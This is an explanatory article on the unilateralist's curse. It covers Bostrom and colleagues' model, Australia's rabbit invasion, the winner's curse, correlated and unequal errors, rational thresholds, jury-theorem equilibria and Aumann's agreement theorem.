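# The unilateralist's curse and norms of deference for irreversible actions

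## The problem of many actors and one irreversible step

The unilateralist's curse is a problem in group decision-making that arises when several people, companies or countries can each take a step that affects everyone, without the others' consent. Their judgments will differ, and the step happens as soon as the most optimistic of them favours it. Harmful steps therefore happen too often, even when every member of the group means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) sets out the argument and takes one of its examples from the history of Australian farming.

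In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Victoria, asked his family in England to send him rabbits to hunt on his estate. Twenty-four landed in Melbourne on Christmas Day. Within three years there were thousands, and over about fifty years rabbits spread across most of the continent, faster than any other introduced mammal on record. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) compared genetic data from 187 rabbits to test whether Austin's animals caused the invasion. Of the 62 from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to one closely related group, and their nearest British relatives came from the part of South West England where Austin's family had caught the rabbits they sent. Rabbits still cost Australian agriculture an estimated $200 million a year, according to the University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves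 Australian rabbit plague puzzle*.

Bostrom and his co-authors write that many people were in a position to introduce wild rabbits before Austin did, but the historical record is more complicated. In *The role of quoll (Dasyurus) predation in the outcome of pre-1900 introductions*, Peacock and Abbott (2013) gathered nearly 300 records of people importing, selling, moving or releasing rabbits between 1788 and 1900, more than 90 of which predate Austin's release. But the early arrivals were mostly domestic animals, some with floppy ears and fancy coats, and they died out or stayed where they were. Peacock and Abbott attribute this to quolls, which are small marsupial predators. Alves and colleagues know of no written record of anyone but Austin releasing wild rabbits on the mainland.

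Nobody seems to have recorded other landowners considering the same step and deciding against it. Wild rabbits were hard to catch and ship, so expense may have held people back as much as judgment did. The Australian National University's *Life sentences* names another landowner, Thomas Holt, who imported rabbits for sport. The case is a very good example of one person's decision settling a matter for a continent, but it is weaker evidence that Austin overrode a cautious majority.

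Austin was not obviously foolish either. He reportedly said that "the introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm", though *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the same paper, cites only a 2007 magazine article for the remark. If he did say it, seventy years of failed releases gave him reason to believe it.

### The basic terms

An *initiative* is the step under dispute, such as releasing an animal, publishing a finding or putting a product on the market. In a *unilateralist situation*, each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative regardless of what the others want. The *unilateralist's curse* is the tendency for initiatives to go ahead too often in such situations when well-meaning actors each follow their own estimate of an initiative's value.

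Bostrom and colleagues introduce the unilateralist's curse with invented scenarios. In one, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a variant of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help others prepare defences, but it could also give someone a biological weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the work at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. In another scenario, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by emitting sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the downsides and goes ahead, and the average global temperature drops by almost one degree.

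All twenty nations are trying to estimate the value of the aerosols to the world as a whole, and every estimate contains some error. Suppose that overestimates and underestimates are equally common. The errors would largely cancel out if the nations acted on their average estimate. But nothing requires them to do so, and one nation can act even if the other nineteen refuse.

A *naive actor* acts exactly when their own estimate of the initiative's value is positive. In a group of naive actors, the initiative goes ahead if the highest estimate is positive, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Each additional nation that acquires the technology could be badly wrong, which raises the probability of a mistaken release. If the aerosols would do good, naive decisions cause little trouble, since only one nation needs to recognize the benefit.

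The stakes need not be global. In another invented case, a sports team plans a surprise party for its coach, and one player gives the surprise away because he thinks it would be more fun to tell.

### The winner's curse

Economists know the same pattern from auctions. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler 1988) credits the idea to three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. Several companies bid for the right to drill on a tract. The oil is worth roughly the same to whichever company gets it, but nobody knows how much there is, and the experts' estimates vary enormously. The company whose experts guessed highest tends to bid highest and win, and then to find that it paid more than the tract was worth, or at least that it earns less than it expected. The engineers wrote that a bidder who beats two or three rivals may feel fine about it, but one who beats fifty should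 feel "ill."

*I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983) describes a classroom test of the idea, in which business students in Boston bid on jars of coins and other small objects. Each jar was worth $8, which the students did not know. Their average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid over 48 auctions was $10.01. A group that underestimates the value on average can still produce a winner who overpays, because the highest bid wins.

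The winner's curse gets worse as the number of bidders grows. In experiments that Thaler describes, bidders in groups of three to five generally made a profit, while those in groups of six or seven lost money. The bidders in larger groups bid more aggressively, when they should have been more careful. Evidence from real oil leases is mixed. One analysis of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico found that companies lost money on average. Another, which made different assumptions about prices and interest rates, found that they made a profit, though 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more had they bid less.

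The winner's curse depends on the object having a common value, meaning that it is worth the same to every bidder. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) gives the example of dealers bidding for a raw diamond that each of them would cut and resell. The winning dealer learns that all the others thought the stone was worth less, so sensible dealers protect themselves by bidding below their own best estimate. In a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, the dinner's value depends on each bidder's own tastes, and the highest bidder may simply want it most.

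The winner's curse differs from the unilateralist's curse only in what the actors want. A bidder wants a purchase that benefits itself, while an actor in a unilateralist situation, as Bostrom and colleagues define it, wants to act only if doing so serves the common good. This difference affects who bears the loss. An oil company that overbids loses its own money and so has good reason to study its mistake, whereas the nation that wrongly releases aerosols spreads the harm over the nineteen nations that declined.

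### Races, clashing values and recklessness

Several other problems that end with somebody doing what most people think they should not are easily mistaken for the curse. In a race, for example, rivals may all believe that a step is dangerous and take it anyway, because each would rather be first than second. Better information about the danger may change nothing, but penalties or a binding treaty can stop a race by changing what the rivals stand to gain. The curse can arise without rivalry, even among actors who already want the same thing. Its basic version assumes that the initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it, so nobody gains by going first.

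Real cases often mix the two. Austin wanted something to shoot at and was not acting for the common good. Bostrom and colleagues note in their 2013 version that a self-interested actor can harm the public either because private and public interests diverge or because the actor overestimates the private benefit. Austin's case has elements of both, since the rabbits soon overran his own estate too.

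Clashes of values are harder to distinguish from the curse. Suppose the scientist who reveals the virus has judged the risks correctly but cares less than the others about the people who would die. Then the group is closer to the bidders for the celebrity dinner than to the diamond dealers. There is no shared true value for the scientist to have overestimated, so the argument from error no longer applies. A disagreement that persists after everyone has shared their evidence does not prove that values are the cause, because people often keep disagreeing about plain matters of fact even after a thorough briefing.

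The unilateralist's curse is distinct from recklessness or a general bias towards optimism, either of which would lead an actor to get things wrong even with nobody else around. The curse appears in a group of careful people whose errors lean neither way, and it disappears if the group shrinks to one. Urging everyone to think harder helps only to the extent that it makes their estimates more accurate. Habitual pessimism may offset the curse in a group of moderate size, but as long as any actor could be wrong enough to go ahead, the chance that someone does rises with the size of the group.

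### Why irreversibility matters

When a step is irreversible, only the decision to take it is final. A group that holds back can always reconsider, and so can anyone who joins it later. Each year that nobody released wild rabbits, the next landowner could still decide whether to, but a single release settled the matter permanently.

Australians tried to control the rabbits. The National Museum of Australia's *Rabbits introduced* describes a fence more than 3,000 kilometres long across Western Australia, which workers finished in 1907, after the rabbits had already crossed into the state. By the late 1940s there were about 600 million rabbits. In 1950 scientists began new trials of myxomatosis, a virus that kills rabbits. It spread very quickly, but the rabbits began to develop resistance. The same thing happened with another virus after 1995. At least 150 million feral rabbits remain.

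Irreversible steps also leave no room to learn by repetition, and people learn slowly even when they can repeat a decision. Thaler reports an exercise in which 69 business students bid for a company whose true worth only the owner knew. Any bid above zero lost money on average. After twenty rounds, with real money at stake and the result announced each time, five of the students had learned to bid a dollar or less.

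The curse is milder when a step can be undone, but it still applies. A nation could at least halt its aerosol programme, whereas nobody can recall a published method for making a virus. Even so, undoing a step takes resources, the damage may come before anyone notices it, and actors who disagree can waste effort, with one side repeatedly reversing what the other has done.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument and asks where it makes a practical difference. He imagines a researcher whose software finds a promising malaria drug but also flags possible side effects. With many competing researchers making the same choice, this looks like a unilateralist situation, yet Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because drug approval has many later stages that can catch dangerous drugs. He also doubts that a single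 city would start cooling the planet over the world's objections, given how much practice countries have had at negotiating agreements. In his view, the curse matters most where society has no such protection: rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields, and new technologies. His example of weak regulation is leaded petrol, since the governments of the 1920s were not equipped to catch that kind of pollution. He places future artificial intelligence in all three categories. His examples differ mainly in whether anyone can still stop the step after the first actor has taken it.

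### When any one actor can block

The reverse of the curse is the *spoiler case*, in which any one actor can block an initiative and too little gets done. The standard example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto any non-procedural resolution. The Soviet Union used its veto in the Council's early years to keep new members out of the UN. Later examples in the 2016 paper are American vetoes of resolutions criticising Israel, and Russian and Chinese vetoes of resolutions on Syria.

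National interest surely explains some of these votes. But when the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the text would get in the way of peace talks, which is a claim about the common good. To the extent that such claims are sincere, the Council has the curse in reverse, because whichever of the five permanent members has the lowest estimate of a resolution's value can block it, and that estimate is likely to be too low. Bostrom and colleagues find an older case in Norse mythology, where the god Baldr could leave the underworld if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused.

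A rule of unanimous consent is therefore a poor remedy for the curse. It stops harmful initiatives that one optimist would have launched, but it also blocks good ones whenever a single pessimist objects.

### Where the idea came from

The earliest document on the subject is Armstrong (2012), *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, a five-page technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. Armstrong describes it as an addendum to a paper that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg had "in preparation", so the idea was theirs, though his report came out first. It already contains the comparison with auctions and the reverse case, in which a policy needs everyone's agreement.

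That December, Sandberg wrote in a mailing list message, *Unilateralist* (2012), that he enjoyed how the paper led to a conclusion he intuitively disliked, "deferring to consensus rather than striking out gloriously individually". The working paper followed in 2013 and named the remedy the principle of conformity. Under this principle, actors in a unilateralist situation should lower their chance of acting alone by just enough to remove the group's bias.

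*Social Epistemology* received the article in November 2014 and published it online on 26 January 2016. By then Bostrom and colleagues had added the Security Council and several examples from science and the press. They had also dropped a passage about a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom can destroy it by walking out, where deferring to one another would benefit the bosses but make everyone else less safe.

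## The basic model and what its assumptions do

Bostrom and colleagues put the argument into a small mathematical model. N actors can each undertake an initiative whose true value to the common good is V*. The initiative makes the world better if V* is positive and worse if it is negative. Bostrom and colleagues leave open what the common good consists of. In a footnote to their 2013 version, they allow it to include how wellbeing is distributed, and even things valuable apart from anyone's wellbeing.

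None of the actors knows V*. Each forms an estimate equal to V* + d, where d is that actor's error. The errors are random and independent, so learning that one actor has guessed too high gives no information about the others' errors. All the errors follow the same distribution, where F(x) is the chance that an error is no greater than x.

### From one actor to many

A naive actor goes ahead when V* + d > 0, or equivalently when d > −V*. If the initiative is worth −1, for example, the actor goes ahead only if it overestimates the value by more than 1. The actor therefore holds back with probability F(−V*) and goes ahead with probability 1 − F(−V*).

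Because the errors are independent, the chance that all N actors hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. In every other case at least one of them acts. The chance of that is

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of errors then fall between −1 and 1, so an initiative worth −1 is bad by roughly the size of a typical error. F(1) is 0.841, so a lone actor wrongly goes ahead with such an initiative 15.9% of the time. With two actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.841², or 29.2%.

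| Number of actors | Chance that someone acts if V* = −1 | Chance that someone acts if V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 36.9% |

Bostrom and colleagues write that the chance passes 50% "for just four agents". The exact figure for four agents is slightly below 50%, and it passes 50% only with a fifth.

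They also prove that the chance of a mistake approaches certainty as the group grows, however bad the initiative is, unless there is a limit to how wrong anyone can be. This follows because F(−V*), if it is less than 1, approaches zero when raised to higher and higher powers. But the group may need to be very large. If V* is −3, twenty actors have only a 2.7% chance of producing a mistake, and it would take more than 500 to reach 50%.

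The chance that someone undertakes a harmful initiative depends on how bad it is relative to the spread of the actors' errors. If V* is −1 but errors are typically twice as large, the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead rises from 57.8% to 84.2%. Naive actors may therefore undertake even a terrible initiative unless it is obviously terrible. This is one reason Armstrong worries most about rare disasters. There is little data on them, so people have to rely on theoretical models, whose results vary widely.

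### Why unbiased people make a biased group

In this model, a single actor has a 15.9% chance of undertaking an initiative worth −1 and the same chance of passing up one worth +1. With five actors, any of whom can act alone, the chance that at least one undertakes the bad initiative rises to 57.8%, while the chance that all five pass up the good one falls to about one in ten thousand.

Whether the good initiatives that get rescued make up for the bad ones depends on how the values of initiatives are distributed. Suppose they follow a standard normal distribution, so that good and bad initiatives are equally common. Someone who always knew the true value would gain 0.40 per initiative on average. One naive actor gains 0.28, five gain 0.21 and twenty gain 0.09, which is little better than undertaking everything. But if the average initiative is worth +1, five naive actors do slightly better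 than one (1.03 against 0.98). Bad initiatives get through more often as the number of actors grows, but the model alone cannot settle whether the world would be better with fewer people able to act.

The same arithmetic applies when one person chooses among many options, where it is called the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from Smith and Winkler, who introduced the term in 2006. Three options are all worth zero, and someone estimates each with a standard normal error. On average, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high. With thirty options, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the highest estimate is too high by about two standard deviations. In the unilateralist's curse, many people estimate one option, but the highest estimate is inflated by just as much.

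The average behaves in the opposite way. With thirty independent estimates, its typical error is only about 0.18. Bostrom and colleagues therefore call the curse, in a sense, the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. They describe the theorem in terms of average estimates, though strictly it is about majority votes. In the modern form, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a group votes between two alternatives, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has the same better-than-even chance of being right. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

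Actors facing an initiative worth −1 meet these conditions, since each has an 84.1% chance of judging it correctly. With that same individual accuracy, a large enough group would almost never make the wrong choice by majority vote, but would almost always make it if any member could act alone.

### Correlated errors

The assumption that errors are independent is probably the least realistic part of the model. People who have never met can make the same mistake because they read the same flawed study or trained in the same methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but shared evidence, shared concepts and even noise or heat can still push many voters in the same direction.

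One way to model this is to split each actor's error into a part shared by all actors and a part private to that actor. *Sharp threshold for alignment of graph databases with Gaussian weights* (2020) uses this split to study the highest of several equally correlated normal variables. The highest value is the shared part plus the largest private part. Adding actors adds draws of the private part but doesn't change the shared part.

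If the errors of any two actors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of five undertakes an initiative worth −1 is about 41%, down from 57.8% when errors are independent. That is roughly the chance with three independent actors. With twenty actors and the same correlation, the chance is 65%, about the same as with six independent ones. If the correlation is 1, everyone makes the same estimate and the chance is 15.9% however large the group is.

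This does not depend on the numbers chosen. Slepian's lemma, which Koldobsky puts in plain words in *A correlation inequality for the expectations of norms of stable vectors*, implies that the highest of several normal variables tends to be larger when they are less correlated. *Structure, Not Belief* (2026) uses a version with a different threshold for each variable, so the conclusion also covers actors who differ in accuracy.

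Correlation therefore weakens the curse, and judging the risk by the number of actors will often overstate it. Twenty laboratories that rely on one risk assessment are closer to one actor than to twenty, but they are no more likely to be right than a single laboratory is. Correlation also makes it more likely that every actor will pass up a good initiative. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance that all five actors pass up an initiative worth +1 rises from 0.01% to about 1.5%. If the shared assessment is wrong, asking the other laboratories may not reveal the error.

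Errors could also be negatively correlated, for instance if actors deliberately look at a problem from opposing angles. That would make the curse worse, but only up to a limit. *Allocating Variance to Maximize Expectation* (2025) uses the fact that the chance of at least one event happening can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. If five actors each have a 15.9% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is at most about 79%. Diversity of opinion therefore makes it more dangerous to let anyone act alone, even though it makes a majority vote more reliable.

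In the basic model everyone decides once, whereas real actors gather evidence and decide when they feel ready. Stickler and colleagues (2023) modelled agents who receive partly shared evidence over time and commit once it points strongly enough one way. In their model, early decisions are less likely to be correct. In a unilateralist situation the first decision to go ahead determines the outcome, so the 41% figure may overstate how much shared evidence helps.

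### Unequal accuracy

If actors differ in accuracy, each has their own chance of wrongly going ahead, and the chance that nobody acts is the product of their separate chances of holding back. Four careful actors whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 together have an 8.8% chance of undertaking an initiative worth −1. Adding a fifth actor whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 raises that chance to 36.9%. In about three-quarters of the cases where the five-actor group goes ahead, the fifth actor is the only one who wanted to.

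Less competent members can also make a majority vote worse, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but the other members can outvote them. When anyone can act alone, the least reliable actor has most of the influence over whether a bad initiative goes ahead, and the others' accuracy does not restrain that actor. This is more reason to worry, especially when a technology is getting cheaper and newcomers have less experience than the pioneers.

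*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* works through a similar case. Ten groups campaign on behalf of AI systems that might deserve moral consideration. Each must judge whether to turn the subject into a national political issue, and each has a 90% chance of judging correctly. If doing so would be a mistake, the chance that all ten avoid it is only about 35%. If scrutiny of their plans, partly by outsiders, cut each group's error rate from 10% to 3%, that chance would rise to about 74%. But nearly all of the groups would have to improve. If only one did, the chance would be less than 38%.

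The essay also questions the assumption that an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it. People who judge badly may also carry out their plans badly. If so, the actors most likely to launch a harmful initiative are also likely to make it more harmful than it needed to be.

### Shared bias

The model so far assumes that estimates are unbiased. If they are too high by half a standard deviation on average, the chance that at least one of five actors undertakes an initiative worth −1 rises from 57.8% to 84.2%. If they are too low by the same amount, the chance falls to 29.2%. Such a bias is a separate problem from the curse, but in practice their effects combine.

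There are reasons to expect people to be optimistic about the initiatives they consider. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* points out that people tend to favour their own ideas, and may have come up with an idea because they have a blind spot about its flaws. Selection may matter even more, because those who can act are disproportionately those who liked the idea in the first place. Bostrom and colleagues note, when discussing who should have a vote, that some people cannot undertake an initiative only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never developed the means. For example, a laboratory that thinks a kind of virus research is too dangerous does not usually learn how to do it.

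The larger the group, the more pessimistic its members must be to offset the curse. A single unbiased actor has a 15.9% chance of going ahead with an initiative worth −1. To bring a group's risk down to that level, five actors would each have to underestimate the initiative's value by about 0.83 on average, and twenty by about 1.38. A group's natural pessimism is unlikely to match the amount its size requires.

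### Differing values and attitudes to risk

The model assumes that there is a true V*, the same for everyone. Jury theorems rest on the same kind of assumption, which some critics reject because they doubt that moral or political questions have correct answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that jury theorems need only a standard of correctness that does not depend on how the group decides. A society's settled values might provide one, even if morality is not objective in any deeper sense.

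If the actors do not share a standard, the initiative is just as likely to happen. Differences in values spread out their verdicts in much the same way as errors do, and one favourable verdict is still enough. But the others then object on grounds of fairness or power, since there is no shared value to overestimate, and better estimates will not resolve their objection.

Attitudes to risk can have a similar effect among people who agree on the goal. According to the essay on digital minds, the least risk-averse actors are likely to take most of the unilateral actions. This adds to the worry, since an actor who has overestimated nothing may still go ahead because they are more willing than the others to gamble with a shared outcome.

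### Costs and barriers

The basic model assumes that actors don't lose money, effort or reputation by acting. If they do, an actor may go ahead only when the estimate of the initiative's value is high enough to justify the loss. Suppose each of five actors requires an estimate above 1 instead of above zero. The chance that someone undertakes an initiative worth −1 then drops from 57.8% to 10.9%, but the chance that all five pass up one worth +1 rises to 3%.

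Blame is one such cost. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) found in *It Only Takes One* that people sometimes hold back because they do not want sole responsibility for a bad outcome, although this reluctance was usually too weak to cancel the curse. Private rewards instead encourage people to act. Scientists win prizes for being first, so a scientist who expects a prize may go ahead with an initiative that looks slightly harmful even to him. Costs therefore weaken the case for worry only when the actor bears them and does not gain more from acting than everyone else does.

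Needing a partner is another barrier. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes a campaign that no group can start alone but any two can start together. If an initiative worth −1 needs two willing actors out of five, the chance that it goes ahead is about 18%, not much higher than for a single actor. With twenty actors the chance rises to 85%, so a barrier that works well in a small field can become nearly useless as the field grows.

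### An unknown number of actors

Often nobody knows how many others could take the same step. If the average number stays the same, this uncertainty somewhat lowers the calculated risk. For example, if a group is equally likely to have one member or nine, the chance that someone undertakes an initiative worth −1 is about 47%, compared with 57.8% for a group known to have five. Each extra actor adds less risk than the one before, so having nine members instead of five raises the risk by less than having one instead of five lowers it.

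Misjudging the average number of actors is a bigger danger. Armstrong points out that many cities, as well as countries, could probably afford to cool the planet with aerosols, so counting only countries would greatly underestimate the risk. If an initiative is worth −2, going from 20 independent actors to 200 raises the chance that at least one goes ahead from 37% to 99%.

Naive actors ignore all this, because they look only at their own estimates. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that informal accounts of the curse often fail to mention how irrational that is. An actor who wants to allow for the others needs at least a rough idea of how many there are, but Bostrom and colleagues noted in 2013 that people in a unilateralist situation may not know that the others exist.

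## Rational actors who cannot confer

An actor who knows about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it without consulting the others. For example, a decision by the scientist to publish the details of an airborne virus makes little difference if someone else will publish them anyway. Her choice settles the outcome only if everyone else holds back, in which case she is *decisive* (voting theorists say "pivotal"). She should therefore estimate the value of publishing given that all the others have decided against it, even though she does not know whether they have.

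A rational actor's final estimate can be very different from her first impression. Suppose that the values of possible initiatives follow a standard normal distribution, and that the actors' errors do too. An actor whose estimate is 1 should then expect a true value of only 0.5, even if she is the only actor, because half of the variation in estimates is error. If four naive actors have also looked at the initiative and all held back, the expected value falls to about −0.54. She has not heard from the other four, but her choice only matters if they all thought the initiative was harmful, so she should decide as if they did.

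The diamond dealers who bid below their own best estimates reason in the same way. Bostrom and colleagues call this *bid shading*, in which each bidder offers only what the object would be worth to her if she won. *Hypothetical Expected Utility* (2021) treats the winner's curse and the failure to think about being decisive as the same mistake, one that people in a 2014 experiment made even in a very simple setting. But an oil company that shades its bid avoids overpaying whatever its rivals do, while a scientist who keeps quiet still suffers the harm if a less careful colleague publishes.

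### How cautious to be

The figure of −0.54 assumes that the other four actors are naive. If they are also cautious, their inaction is weaker evidence against the initiative, because some of them may have thought it mildly good and still declined to act. How cautious each actor should be therefore depends on how cautious the others are.

For actors who cannot confer, Bostrom and colleagues look for the threshold that gives the best results if everyone uses it. Each actor goes ahead only if their estimate of the initiative's value is above the threshold. An actor whose estimate is exactly at the best threshold would expect the initiative to have zero net value if all the other estimates were below it.

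A lone actor's best threshold is zero. With values and errors distributed as above, the best threshold rises to 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. If four actors raise their threshold from zero to 1, the chance that at least one of them undertakes an initiative worth −1 falls from 49.9% to 8.8%. The chance that all four pass up an initiative worth +1 rises from less than 0.1% to about 6%. Caution is still better on balance. Five actors gain an average of 0.33 per initiative with their best threshold and 0.21 with a threshold of zero, while a lone actor gains 0.28.

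To use the threshold correctly, actors need to know roughly how large the group is, how the values of initiatives are distributed, how large errors tend to be, that the errors are independent, and that the others are following the same strategy. A threshold meant for a small group is too low for a large one. If twenty actors each believe they are one of four, and so use a threshold of 1, there is a 37% chance that someone undertakes an initiative worth −1.

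The strategy also achieves little if only one actor adopts it. If four of five actors stay naive, the fifth can, even by never acting, reduce the chance of that mistake only from 57.8% to 49.9%.

### The jury model

The idea of voting as if one's vote were decisive comes from the study of elections and juries. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that it can be irrational for everyone to vote according to their own evidence, even if they all want the same result. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) applied this in *Convicting the Innocent* to juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt knows that her vote matters only if all the others have voted to convict, which suggests that her doubts may be misplaced. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that a unanimity rule can therefore lead to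 high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that larger juries may convict more innocent people.

Under such a rule any one juror can force an acquittal, just as any one scientist can publish. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* uses this parallel to analyse the virus scenario. Publishing the paper is equally likely to be good or harmful. Each scientist gets a private signal, favourable or unfavourable, and each signal is right with the same probability. The scientists all want the same thing, and in the simplest case publishing a harmful paper is as bad as withholding a good one.

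Suppose fifteen scientists have signals that are 75% accurate, and each publishes if her own signal is favourable. A favourable signal triples the odds that the paper is good, and an unfavourable one cuts them to a third. If a scientist with a favourable signal is decisive, the other fourteen must all have had unfavourable ones. The odds that the paper is good are then 1 to 3^13, or about one in 1.6 million, so she should stay silent. Everyone following their own signal is therefore not an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no actor can do better by changing only her own.

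Universal silence is not an equilibrium either. If the others would stay silent whatever they thought, a scientist learns nothing from their silence. A scientist with a favourable signal then has a 75% chance of being right and should publish. But if everyone reasons this way, silence becomes informative again.

The way out is a *mixed strategy*, in which actors randomise. Scientists with unfavourable signals stay silent, and those with favourable signals publish with some probability x. Any given scientist then stays silent with probability 1 − 0.75x if the paper is good and 1 − 0.25x if it is harmful. For a scientist with a favourable signal to be willing to randomise, she must regard the two possibilities as equally likely once she assumes that she is decisive:

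3 × ((1 − 0.75x) / (1 − 0.25x))^14 = 1

The solution is x ≈ 0.145, so each scientist with a favourable signal publishes about 15% of the time. At that rate, silence from the other fourteen is exactly as strong a piece of evidence as one unfavourable signal, so it cancels a scientist's own favourable one.

| Number of actors | Chance of publishing on a favourable signal | Harmful paper published | Good paper withheld | Harmful paper published if actors are naive |
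|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 70% | 44% | 11% | 58% |
| 5 | 43% | 43% | 14% | 76% |
| 15 | 15% | 43% | 18% | 98.7% |
| 100 | 2% | 42% | 19% | over 99.9% |

Rational actors do far better than naive ones, but they still publish a harmful paper 43% of the time. Adding more actors does not help, because their combined silence is never stronger evidence than a single signal. As the group grows, the chance of publishing a harmful paper approaches 1 − (1/3)^(1/2), or 42%, and the chance of withholding a good one approaches (1/3)^(3/2), or 19%.

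Counting both kinds of mistake, fifteen rational scientists are wrong 30% of the time, while one scientist deciding alone is wrong 25% of the time. Armstrong suspected in 2012 that identical actors could do better if someone gave them different roles, and in this example they can. If fourteen of the scientists never publish and the fifteenth follows her own signal, the error rate falls to 25%. But they would have to settle the roles beforehand.

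Armstrong also proved that the best strategy identical actors can share is always an equilibrium, so none of them can improve the expected result by departing from it alone. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, had derived similar results for voters with common interests. But the equilibrium is weak if the strategy involves randomising. As long as the other fourteen stick to 15%, a scientist who always publishes on a favourable signal does no harm on average, so she has little reason to hold back. If all fifteen reason this way, they will all publish whenever their signal is favourable, as naive actors would.

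The results also depend on the stakes. If publishing a harmful paper is twice as bad as withholding a good one, the error rates in a very large group approach 18% for publishing harmful papers and 54% for withholding good ones. If it is more than three times as bad, nobody should publish on the basis of a 75% accurate signal, not even a scientist working alone. For a possible biological weapon, the harm could easily be more than three times the benefit. Rational actors with weak evidence would then all stay silent, however many there were.

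### Evidence that comes in degrees

It seems odd that rational scientists would roll dice to decide whether to publish a dangerous paper. They do so mostly because the model assumes that evidence is either favourable or unfavourable, with nothing in between. Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, allowed the strength of evidence to vary. Each juror then uses a cutoff, as in Bostrom and colleagues' model, and is indifferent only if their evidence falls exactly on it. In the virus scenario, the 15% who publish would be the scientists with the strongest evidence in favour of publishing.

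Actors make far fewer errors if they know their exact estimates than if they know only whether those estimates are positive. Suppose that an initiative is worth either +1 or −1, with even odds, and that fifteen actors estimate its value with standard normal errors. Each actor alone would judge it correctly 84% of the time. If they learned only whether their own estimate was positive, they would undertake a harmful initiative 32% of the time in equilibrium and pass up a good one 11% of the time. If they know their exact estimates, they do best to act only on estimates above about 1.76, which lowers those rates to 4% and 2% because only actors with exceptionally strong evidence in favor go ahead.

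*A Bayesian model of voting in juries* (2001), the later published version of the paper, proves that under a unanimity rule the chance of a mistake does not approach zero as the jury grows if and only if there is a limit to how strong a signal of innocence can be. For initiatives, the equivalent is a limit to how strong the evidence in favour can be. There is no such limit when errors are normally distributed, because a high enough estimate is overwhelming evidence that the initiative is good.

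In practice, a very positive estimate may just be a mistake. Suppose one estimate in ten has errors three times as large as usual, and nobody allows for this. With the cutoff still at 1.76, the chance that someone undertakes the harmful initiative rises from 4% to 27%. The method works very well if actors know how wrong estimates can be, but this is hard to know for a new technology.

### Whether rational people can disagree

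A theorem in Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) seems to imply that the problem should never arise among rational people. The theorem concerns two people with the same *prior*, the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence. Each then sees different evidence and arrives at a new probability, called a *posterior*, for some event. If these posteriors are common knowledge, they must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

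The idea is that another rational person's opinion is evidence. Econlib (2015) quotes the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who call it "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". If one scientist thinks the virus paper is good and another thinks it is harmful, each should wonder what the other knows that she doesn't. Neither can keep her original view once she has fully taken the other's into account. If all the actors reached the same estimate this way, no one would be optimistic enough to go ahead against the judgment of the rest.

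The theorem guarantees that people agree, but they can still be wrong. Suppose the virus is dangerous if and only if it carries exactly one of two mutations, and each mutation independently has a 50% chance of being present. One scientist has tested for the first and another for the second. Both put the chance of danger at 50%, and both know that they agree. If they shared their test results, they would know for certain whether the virus is dangerous.

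It also has little bearing on actors who cannot confer, because they do not know each other's opinions. Bostrom and colleagues point out that obstacles to sharing data can also make it hard for everyone's honest estimates to become common knowledge.

They also call the assumption of identical priors "problematic". Two scientists may have started with different views about how often dangerous knowledge gets misused, perhaps because of their training or temperament. They could then see the same evidence and disagree indefinitely without either making a mistake in reasoning.

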